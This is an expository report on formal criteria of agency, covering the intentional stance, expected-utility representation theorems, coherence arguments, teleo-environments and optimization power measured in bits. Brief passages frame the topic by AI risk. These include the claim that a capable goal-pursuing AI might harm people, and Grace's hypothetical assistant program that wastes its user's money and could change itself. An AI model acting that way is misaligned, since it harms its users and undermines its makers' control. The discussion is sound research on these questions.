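# Formal criteria for agency, and endorsement as a measure of it

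## What a formal criterion of agency has to do

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all apply the word to humans, but they agree less about what else it covers. A thermostat turns on the boiler when the room gets cold. An ant walks round an obstacle on its way to food. A chess program finds the one move that saves its rook. Unlike a rock, all three seem to be pursuing a goal. But it is hard to say what the thermostat has that the rock lacks, or whether the thermostat has enough of it to count as an agent.

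Several researchers have tried to replace this impression with a formal criterion, a mathematical rule that determines whether a system is an agent, or to what degree. Some look for consistent preferences, some for outcomes too good to be chance, and some for behaviour that is easier to predict if one assumes a goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In 2023, Abram Demski proposed asking whether an observer who learned the system's choice would then make the same choice, which he calls endorsement. In this report, the candidate is the system whose agency is in question, and the observer is whoever judges it, with beliefs of its own.

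The dispute over whether a thermostat is an agent shows why anyone would want such a rule. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, list Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence among the works that count simple feedback devices as agents. They contrast these works with the philosophers Hans Jonas (1953) and Fred Dretske (1999), for whom a thermostat at most behaves as if it were an agent. More recently, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent, because it compares the temperature with a setpoint but does not appraise the significance of anything. If each side writes down a rule, they can at least find the premise they disagree about instead of trading intuitions indefinitely. They can also apply the rules to systems about which nobody has a settled intuition, which is the use Kenton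 and colleagues have in mind. An advanced AI system may consist of many parts, trained in phases with different goals, and its builders may not know which part, if any, is the agent. This matters because an artificial agent that competently pursues its goals might be dangerous.

### The intentional stance

Much of the formal work goes back to an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, one finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. This is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and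 desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. By default, one assumes that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience, so ascribing a false belief to it requires a special explanation.

The method works on people nearly all the time, and fairly well on mammals, fish, insects and chess computers. It even works on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, and used that theory to protect a water pump.

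That is already a warning that the stance is easy to apply, and Dennett gives an example himself. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and that desire would stay put, and the lectern does stay put, so the prediction succeeds. Dennett replies that we gain nothing by it, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and picked the belief and the desire to fit. With people and chess computers, the stance often yields predictions that we have no other practical way to get, and for Dennett a true believer is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way.

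This is close to a criterion, but it doesn't specify how reliable or voluminous the predictions must be, or what they should be compared with. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers one possible comparison, called a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those episodes. The description "it wants food" does cover them, so it picks out a pattern that the chemical explanations miss. For a thermostat with one sensor and one switch, a single mechanical explanation may cover everything that talk of wants covers. Philosophers also disagree about whether the stance's success is a fact about the candidate or depends partly on the observer's limitations.

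### The basic terms, with a mouse on ice

The formal criteria share a few terms from probability and decision theory, which an example from Kenton and colleagues can introduce. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. These two numbers form a *probability distribution* because they cover all the possibilities and add up to 1. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. The 0.75 is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. In this case, it is the probability that the mouse lands on the right given that it chose right.

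A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes more preferred. The mouse's is 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for going without. The *expectation* of a quantity is its average, weighted by the probabilities, so the expected utility of each choice is:

- right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

An agent that maximises expected utility goes right.

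Now add darkness to the example, so that the mouse learns only whether it has eaten and not where it landed. It goes right and finds nothing. Its distribution before this evidence, with 0.9 on the right-hand square, is the *prior*. If the cheese is on the right, the mouse must have slipped, which had probability 0.25. If the cheese is on the left, the mouse must have kept its footing, which had probability 0.75. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

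0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75

The new distribution, with 0.75 on the right, is the *posterior*. If the cheese stays where it is and the mouse tries again from the middle, a second failure lowers that probability to 0.5 and a third lowers it to 0.25, making left the better choice. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation. "Go right until three tries have failed, then go left" is a policy, and so is "always go right", which doesn't depend on the evidence.

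These probabilities are always somebody's beliefs. The mouse may give the right-hand square a probability of 0.9, while an onlooker who saw the experimenter put the cheese on the left gives it 0 and would go left. Both choose sensibly given their own beliefs, so a criterion that uses an observer has to specify whose probabilities go into the formula.

### How to test a criterion

Matthew Tugby, a philosopher who writes on the older "cybernetic" theory of goals, explains how hard it is to analyze goal-directedness without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. Circularity is fairly easy to spot, because the definition uses the word "goal" or a synonym such as "trying". Counterexamples and triviality are harder to spot. Formal criteria also raise two further questions, one about experiments and one about boundaries.

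The obvious first test of a criterion is to apply it to familiar cases, and six cover most of the difficulties: a rock, a thermostat, an ant, a child, a chess program and a company. Nobody thinks the rock is an agent. The thermostat is a borderline case. The ant is alive and purposeful but knows very little. The child is plainly an agent, though an adult watching it will often know better than to do what it does. The chess program plays better than the person judging it but has no pursuits besides chess. The company sets its prices to maximise profit, but it has no body and consists of people who are themselves agents. A criterion that counts the rock as an agent or excludes the child has a serious problem, but its answer on the thermostat can hardly refute it, because informed people disagree about that case.

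Invented cases can test a criterion more finely. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for stopping the water. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, replace the mouse with a cheese-craving stone. The stone cannot move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so every route to it is optimal. Any criterion that compares what a candidate does with the best it could do needs to handle cases like these.

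Even a criterion that handles every example correctly may turn out to exclude nothing. This is the general form of the lectern problem, and only a proof can rule it out. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a rock could be credited with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also recall an old result from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits every possible behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other.

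McGregor and colleagues prove that it does not help much to require a goal for which the candidate's behaviour is the *only* best one. In their framework, the theorist ascribes to a system both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, and asks whether the system's policy would give the highest chance of success if those beliefs were true. For any deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance, the theorist can ascribe the belief that the system can succeed only by doing exactly what it does, and that any departure rules out success permanently. The policy is then uniquely optimal. This construction works for a thermostat, a clockwork toy or a lectern. A criterion of agency therefore cannot just require that some goal and some beliefs make sense of the behaviour. It needs a further restriction, and much of the disagreement between the proposals is over what that restriction should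 be.

Experiments test whether a criterion gives sensible answers when someone computes it. The cleanest design uses systems whose nature the experimenter knows in advance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a small simulated world of walls and coloured balloons and steered a triangle through it in circles, along the walls, straight to a balloon, or at random for 100 steps. They then calculated whether a goal or a mechanical reflex better explained each path. A test like this can reveal a flaw in a criterion, but passing it is modest evidence. The world was tiny and contained only four possible goals. The experimenters also picked the paths using their own sense of what looks purposeful, and they had not yet compared the results with other people's judgements.

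Another question is how much work someone has to do before applying the criterion. Orseau and colleagues explicitly assume "a clearly identified system" with inputs and outputs. Identifying the system is easy for a triangle on a grid. It may be much harder for a company, since one has to decide whether the shareholders, the suppliers and the software belong to the candidate or to its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity.

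Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), focuses mainly on this preliminary step, because one cannot attribute a series of actions to something without being able to follow it through time. His examples include gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulated world in which cells switch on and off by a fixed rule. Methods that pick out patterns one moment at a time cannot determine whether a glider that emerges from a collision is one of the two that collided. Biehl proposes looking for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. He notes that soap bubbles also have this property, so finding such a pattern is not enough to identify an agent.

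### Degrees of agency, and looking inside

Some criteria give a yes-or-no answer. Abel and colleagues use a four-part definition of this kind, largely due to Barandiaran and co-authors: a system has agency if and only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour in light of that goal.

Others give a number, but these numbers measure different things. Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a system is an agent, so a value of 0.5 means that an observer is undecided, not that the system is half an agent. A measure by MacDermott and co-authors, which Rajcic and Søgaard examine at length, gives a degree of agency. It is lowest when the mouse moves at random and highest when the mouse takes only the uniquely best steps towards the cheese.

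Dennett gives a reason to expect agency to come in degrees. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its internal state is about heat. If we add an eye that can detect shivering occupants, some geographical information, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it becomes harder and harder to imagine the mechanism controlling anything else, but no single addition marks the point at which it starts to have beliefs about the room.

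Criteria also differ in the evidence they admit. A behavioural test uses only what the candidate does, or would do in other circumstances, while a mechanistic test examines its internal workings. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mechanistic test by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the internal activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback. Xu and Rivera took sparse feedback to be the mark of goal-directedness. This approach avoids defining a goal in advance, but it depends on the choice of examples, because the classifier learns whatever separates the systems its makers chose to call goal-directed from the rest.

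The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. Someone who watches its games will say that it wants to win, and will predict its play well on that assumption. If they then inspect the network, they will find a long list of apparently arbitrary weights that turn a board position into a move.

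## Preferences: an agent is what maximises expected utility

Economists and statisticians require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, and they express this requirement as axioms. A *representation theorem* is a proof that a candidate whose choices obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem suggests counting a candidate as an agent if its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function.

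### Three theorems and a worked example

As McGregor and colleagues explain, the three best-known theorems differ in what the candidate has to rank. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem (1944), it ranks *lotteries*, which yield each outcome with a stated probability. The usual modern version has four axioms. The candidate can compare any two lotteries. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Under the fourth axiom, *independence*, a candidate that prefers A to B still does after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery. If a candidate satisfies all four axioms, it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

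That theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, but Leonard Savage (1954) doesn't. His candidate ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, means a dry walk if it rains and a needless burden if it doesn't. His central axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, says that the candidate's preference between two acts doesn't depend on the states in which they have the same outcome. One of the other axioms says that the candidate's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Savage derives both a utility function and a probability distribution from preferences that satisfy the axioms, so an observer who knows the candidate's preferences can also work out its beliefs.

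Richard Jeffrey wanted a theory that didn't separate acts, states and outcomes, and Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem for it. In this theory, the candidate ranks propositions by how welcome it would find the news that they are true. If two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" must rank between them. A further axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose two incompatible propositions are equally welcome, and joining either of them by "or" to some third, less welcome proposition gives equally welcome results. This suggests that the two are equally probable, so the axiom requires the same to hold whatever the third proposition is. Bolker proved that a candidate of this kind values a proposition at the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the value of "it rains" is a weighted average of the values of rain with an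 umbrella and rain without one. In general, though, several combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same ranking, so the observer cannot always tell how confident the candidate is.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the easiest to try out. Suppose we want the utility function of a child who eats pizza, cookies and carrots. Given the choice of a cookie or a carrot, the child takes the cookie. Given the choice of a pizza or a cookie, the child takes the pizza. We are free to choose the zero and the unit, so let the carrot be 0 and the pizza 1. The third choice is between a cookie for certain and a lottery that gives pizza with probability *p* and a carrot otherwise. We adjust *p* until the child doesn't mind which, and say that this happens at 0.6. Then:

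u(cookie) = 0.6 × u(pizza) + 0.4 × u(carrot) = 0.6

We can now predict choices that we haven't seen. A coin toss between a cookie and a carrot has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the child should prefer it to a lottery with a 0.25 chance of pizza and a 0.75 chance of a carrot. This prediction relies on independence. The cookie is as good as a 0.6 chance of pizza, so we can swap one for the other inside the coin toss, which then gives a 0.3 chance of pizza, compared with 0.25 in the other lottery.

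In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, John Wentworth uses the same three foods to show how the method can break down. His system trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If each trade shows a preference, its utility function would have to satisfy:

u(cookie) > u(pizza) > u(carrot) > u(cookie)

No number is greater than itself, so no such function exists. If the system will pay a penny for each trade, three trades leave it with the cookie it started with and three pence less. This is called a *money pump*, and it is the standard argument that an agent ought to avoid cyclic preferences.

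### Too strict for people, too loose for rocks

If we apply this criterion strictly, it excludes most people. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions that humans are persistently incoherent on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. One choice is between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with a 0.10 chance of five million, a 0.89 chance of one million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The other is between a 0.11 chance of one million and a 0.10 chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the shot at five million in the second. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, these choices imply:

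- from taking the certain million: 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million)
- from taking the shot at five million: 0.10 × u(5 million) > 0.11 × u(1 million)

No utility function satisfies both. But it would be absurd to conclude that these people are not agents.

People who make these choices can still count as maximising expected utility if we distinguish outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail, so the two may be different outcomes with different utilities. But the same defence works for the cyclic trader. A carrot traded for a cookie may be a different outcome from a carrot received as a gift, and the trader may like exactly this series of swaps. Grace gives the example of an airline that sells you a flight to Paris and then a flight home. The airline can't claim to have money-pumped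 you, because you may have wanted to visit Paris and come back.

If we keep dividing outcomes like this, an outcome eventually becomes an entire history, meaning everything the system observes and does from beginning to end. At that point every candidate qualifies. We simply define:

U(history) = 1 if the system does, at every step, what it would in fact do there; 0 otherwise

Any system maximises expected utility for some utility function. We can choose one that gives 1 to every history in which the system behaves as it actually does, and less to every other history. The system then gets an expected utility of 1, whatever the probabilities of the events around it, and a deterministic system would get less by behaving in any other way that could change the history. For example, a rock maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it lies still. There are similar functions for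 the thermostat, the ant, the company and the cyclic trader who has lost three pence. If a system acts at random, the function can give 1 to every history it might produce. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about a single observed history, which is always consistent with a utility function that ranks it above all others.

This doesn't refute the representation theorems. Their axioms constrain a full ranking of lotteries, acts or propositions, and many rankings violate them. The problem arises when an observer sees only behaviour and can choose both the utility function and the outcomes it applies to.

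### Shah's argument and Grace's reply

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a popular argument about advanced AI. That argument starts from *coherence arguments*, which are reasons to believe that whatever you care about, you do best by giving it consistent numerical values and maximising their expected sum. Some concluded that a sufficiently capable AI system would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, possibly in ways that harm us. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces Shah's objection to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

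Shah never formally defines "goal-directed", but one clear case of behaviour that isn't goal-directed is enough for the argument. Grace describes a creature that twitches on the ground. It maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches, yet nobody would expect it to gather resources or resist interference. Fernandez considers Shah's argument technically sound, though he thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace doesn't dispute the logical point either.

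She replies that coherence can matter even if it rules out no behaviour, because it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, and that a system that looks coherent from outside may have internal conflicts.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership with extra classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things, or that it wanted exactly this sequence. But if it actually wants the user to have a membership, to have a better one, and to have money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it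 is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to. Its makers have a similar reason to fix it, and more coherent competitors may displace it.

Grace expects such corrections to be small. A creature that will trade one red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated, such as a ride on a dolphin. It would then waste less and pursue roughly its old aims more effectively, which would make it more goal-directed in Shah's sense. She calls this a guess and doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

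This is a reasonable reply about where AI systems are likely to end up, but it does little to rescue the criterion. Grace compares two parked cars. In one, a couple is happily talking. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. To apply the criterion to what is inside the car, we need to know which inner mechanisms count as preferences. Grace suggests that this depends on something like whether a mechanism tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, and she admits that this resembles the unclear definition of an agent. We would therefore need a criterion of agency to identify the preferences to which this one is supposed to apply.

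### Simpler utility functions, and utility over states

Most people first think the history function is cheating, and they try to rule it out by restricting the utility functions an observer may use. One option is to allow only simple ones. For a chess program, the history function has to list the program's move in every position it could face, so it is about as long as the program itself, while "win the game" is far shorter. Simplicity therefore separates a natural goal from an artificial one when the behaviour is complicated, but it doesn't exclude the rock's history function, which is just "lie still". The function that is zero everywhere is even simpler, and it fits any behaviour. To exclude it, we have to weigh a function's simplicity against how much of the behaviour it accounts for. We are then testing prediction, specifically whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism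 does.

The other common repair is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at the end, and not on how the system got there. Wentworth shows that this has real content. He describes a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player picks one of four operations: double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. An operation that would have no valid result leaves the number alone. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of holding 23 after five turns has to equal the highest of the values of those four numbers after six:

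V(23, 5) = max[V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)]

This is an example of a *Bellman equation*. It holds no matter how many points each final number is worth. If a system acts on stored values like these and the values don't satisfy the equation, an observer can therefore conclude, without guessing the system's goal, that it isn't maximising any utility function over final states. If we also allow points at every turn, the test rules nothing out, because we can work backwards from the last turn, choosing points that justify any values.

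The cyclic trader fails this test. Wentworth assumes that a system picks at random between options it values equally, so a trader that always makes the same swap must strictly prefer what it gets. Without that assumption, the cycle shows only that all three foods have the same value.

The criterion excludes a rock only if the observer credits it with options it doesn't have. Suppose that the rock stays wherever someone puts it, and that we treat moving as an option. Its staying at place A implies that A is worth more than B, but its staying at B implies the reverse. No utility function over final places fits, so the criterion excludes the rock, as we would hope. But a rock can't move itself. If staying is its only option, there is nothing to compare, and every utility function fits. A ball on a hillside meets the criterion even if we do credit it with other options, because it goes downhill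 from wherever it starts, just as it would if it valued low ground.

The restriction also excludes genuine agents. If we judge by final states alone, the tourist who flies to Paris and back has only lost some money. One reader of Wentworth's post gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity along the way. We could accommodate both by including memories, or a record of past conduct, in the description of the final state. But if the record is complete enough, the final state contains the whole history, and the rock's function is available again. Somebody has to decide how much the state may record, because the theorems don't specify it.

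### Options that nobody faces

Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, objects to the assumption we have made so far, that an observer could at least find out the candidate's preferences. The preferences in a representation theorem are supposed to be what the agent would choose if it had the option, but giving it those options would usually mean taking it out of its environment. Nobody can ask an ant to choose between a crumb of sugar for certain and a lottery over two crumbs and none, and an apparatus that forced the choice would put the ant in a very strange situation. Savage's theorem is especially demanding because its acts include every way of pairing states with outcomes, so the candidate must have a preference about an act that produces a dry, sunny picnic if and only if it pours with rain.

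Demski also objects that the theorem is applied from the viewpoint of someone who can predict every decision the agent would make, including decisions it will never face, and who then looks for beliefs and utilities that reproduce them. Demski thinks this hides an important part of how we recognise agents. A weak chess player can't say which move a strong program will make, but can predict that it will win. An observer who could already calculate every move would have no use for that prediction. Demski's own criterion, endorsement, is designed for observers who can't predict the agent's every decision.

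This second complaint suggests a reason why "maximises expected utility" excludes so little. When all of a system's behaviour is already known, it is easy to write down a function that the behaviour maximises. The complaint doesn't show that the theorems give wrong answers, because a criterion could describe an agent correctly even if it requires knowledge that no real observer has.

### A goal event in place of utility

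McGregor and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by starting from behaviour. They don't assume that anyone knows the candidate's preferences, because inferring preferences from choices requires knowing the beliefs behind them, and vice versa. However, they do assume that the theorist, who is the observer in their framework, knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs.

The system has finite sets of possible sensor readings and actions, and time passes in steps. Its policy may involve chance and may depend on everything it has sensed and done before. The theorist pairs this policy with what the paper calls a *teleo-environment*, which receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a signal that is either "success" or "nothing". The system never sees the signal. The theorist ascribes to it the goal of maximising the probability that success occurs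 at least once. The teleo-environment represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it supposedly wants, so it need not resemble the real surroundings. If no policy could do better at achieving this goal in the teleo-environment, the theorist may treat the system as a rational agent with that belief and that goal.

Every system's policy is a best one for some teleo-environment, because all policies are equally good in a teleo-environment where success never comes. A stricter criterion requires the policy to be the *only* best one, so that anyone who knew the goal and the beliefs could work out exactly what the system would do. As we have seen, every deterministic policy meets this criterion for some teleo-environment, and by the main theorem no other policy does.

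*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a companion paper, gives the proof. For deterministic policies, it expresses in probabilities the belief that any departure means permanent failure. In the case of a thermostat, the teleo-environment sends it "cold" and "warm" at random. As long as it responds as a thermostat does, success has a 3/4 chance of occurring at each step, but after one wrong response success can no longer occur. A thermostat that keeps to its rule eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that always breaks the rule at the third step has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64. Every departure lowers the probability of success, because any reading can come up at any time and success is never certain in advance.

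If a mouse tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its probability of success is halfway between that of a mouse that goes left and that of a mouse that goes right. At least one of those two does at least as well as the coin-tosser, so a random policy cannot be the only best policy.

Unique optimality therefore excludes exactly the systems with some randomness in their behaviour. This would be a perverse criterion of agency, because it would leave out a bacterium that searches for food by tumbling in random directions and a poker player who bluffs on the toss of a coin. The rock would meet it trivially, since it has only one possible action and so only one possible policy, which is uniquely optimal in every teleo-environment.

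McGregor and colleagues don't propose it as a criterion. They call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" against the hope of detecting agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They accept that one system can have many interpretations, because they regard the intentional stance as optional. They also admit that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. It can identify which goals and beliefs are consistent with a policy, but not which are better or more natural.

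Requiring the ascribed beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns doesn't exclude any policy that is optimal for some teleo-environment. The framework includes a result that, after each step, such a policy is still optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but it conditions on the assumption that success has not yet occurred as well as on the latest reading. Suppose that the first step has a 0.9 chance of bringing success and leading to a place where action A would bring it again. Otherwise it leads to an identical-looking place where only action B works. An onlooker would think the first place more likely, but the system should still choose B, because in the first place it has already succeeded and its choice no longer matters.

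McGregor and colleagues suspect that the missing restriction concerns cognitive limitations. Instead of comparing a policy with all others, the theorist can compare it only with those that a system with the same limitations could follow. This can change which systems qualify as agents. For example, suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions and cannot remember having passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail. A driver who turns with probability *q* at each junction succeeds with probability (1 − *q*) × *q*, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at *q* = 1/2. Turning with probability 1/2 is therefore uniquely optimal among the policies available to a driver without memory. But the theorist has to know a system's limitations before judging whether it is an agent. And if the comparison includes every deterministic policy, the original result returns,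 and only deterministic systems qualify.

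## Optimization: outcomes better than a baseline

Few things maximise expected utility, which means doing as well as possible. A club chess player misses winning moves, and a driver who knows the city may still take the second-fastest road. We still call both agents because they reach their goals far more often than they would by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quantifies this advantage over chance in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

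### Counting in bits

The example behind it comes from a companion post, *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different. Usually we predict where something will end up by working through the steps in between, as astronomers do with planets. Here Yudkowsky only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

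To measure how much the friend achieves, an observer takes four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, according to the candidate's preferences.
2. Choose a baseline, which is a probability distribution over outcomes in the absence of any optimization.
3. Add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the actual one.
4. Take minus the logarithm, to base 2, of that total.

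optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose the drive has ten junctions with two roads at each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, and only one of them reaches the airport in time. The baseline is a driver who turns at random, who does as well as the friend with probability 1/1,024, so the friend's optimization power is 10 bits. If four routes reached the airport in time, the probability would be 1/256 and the friend would get 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the baseline's chance of doing as well. A driver who misses the flight gets 0 bits, because the baseline is certain to do at least as well, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

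Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky says that someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends the measure from outcomes to actions by averaging over the outcomes an action might lead to. In the example of the mouse on ice, the baseline can be a coin toss between left and right. The coin toss gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.5, so getting the cheese is worth 1 bit and going without is worth 0. Going right succeeds with probability 0.70, so it averages 0.70 bits, while going left averages 0.30. The baseline coin toss itself averages 0.5 bits, so a score above zero is a sign of an agent only if it also exceeds the average for random behaviour.

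The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three equally likely outcomes gets 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a measure that uses utilities, counted upwards from the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening then changes the result. A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), formally states the requirements for a better measure and proves that no measure can meet them all.

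### What a high score is evidence of

Yudkowsky reads the number as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimizer around. A high score should then be strong evidence of an optimizer, but a reader of his post noticed that this can fail. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times. To decide whether a candidate is an agent, we have to compare how probable the actual outcome would be with an agent and without one. The bits measure how good the outcome was, not the probability of agency that Orseau and colleagues compute.

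Another reader complained that the measure ignores the number of attempts. Someone who draws 1,024 routes at random, tries them all in advance and keeps the best has a 63% chance of finding the one good route. If they find it, they score the same 10 bits as a friend who picks it on the first try. Money can also raise the score, since a passenger who can hire a helicopter can reach unlikely destinations. Yudkowsky accepts most of this. He doesn't equate intelligence with bits, and he isn't trying to measure effort, because a problem that one search method can't solve may be trivial for another.

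A more serious difficulty is that the measure takes the ranking of outcomes as given. If we toss a coin 30 times, any particular series of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a billion. If we then say the coin wanted exactly the series it produced, it scores 30 bits. This is the same problem as the rock's history function, except that it now produces a large number. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to something only if doing so shortens our description of what happens, which subjects the goal to a test of prediction.

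### Forgetting the driver

The baseline is a problem even when everyone agrees on the ranking. Demski thinks that optimization power can be a useful notion of agency, but he finds the baseline artificial. Yudkowsky never believed that the car would drive through the city at random. He can't predict the turns, but he expects the car to reach the airport because the friend will make whatever turns it takes. If we use his actual beliefs as the baseline, the friend's score falls as his confidence in the friend rises. If he gives a timely arrival a probability of 0.99, the score drops from 10 bits to about 0.0145.

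To get the 10 bits back, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while remembering the roads, the car and everything else. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would contain an "agency detector", since one has to identify the agent before one can selectively forget it. In that case, we can't use the measure to find agents, only to check something we have already found.

This is a small inconvenience when the agent is a friend driving a car, but a larger one when it is a company. To measure how well the company sets its prices, we could compare its results with what would happen if the staff carried on without the managers, if the firm were gone and somebody else had its factories, or if only the pricing software were removed. Each gives a different baseline and probably a different number of bits, and to choose between them we need to know where the company's agency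 is.

One reader of Demski's post replied that people make these comparisons all the time. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds a grid of suburban houses realises at once that something has been optimizing the landscape. Someone who admires a friend's competence can imagine what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Demski agreed that the comparison is often clear in practice, but doubted that it has a satisfying mathematical form, particularly one that doesn't rely on a separate way of detecting agents.

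The hill example answers the objection better than the driving example. The climber didn't expect any builders, so there was no agent to forget, but this only helps with agents we didn't already know about. Imagining a typical person in the friend's seat replaces one agent with another, so it measures relative skill. If half of all drivers would do as well, the friend gets 1 bit. A child who walks across a room to fetch a toy would get almost none. Yudkowsky describes the same effect when humans judge machines. We tend to take our own intelligence as the baseline, so we give no credit for a solution that looks obvious to us, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard.

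Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had a similar argument. One complained that if you knew everything, nothing would count as an optimizer, and that an optimization program you wrote yourself wouldn't count either, since you know what outcome it will reach. Another replied that the measure concerns how surprised you *would* be if you believed there was no optimizer, which you can work out even if you know there is one. This answers the complaint about knowledge, but it assumes that we can imagine the optimizer absent, which Demski questions. A third reader compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. Getting the desert taco should count for more bits, but it does so only if the baseline already makes it less likely, and this reader called finding the right baseline "the entire problem".

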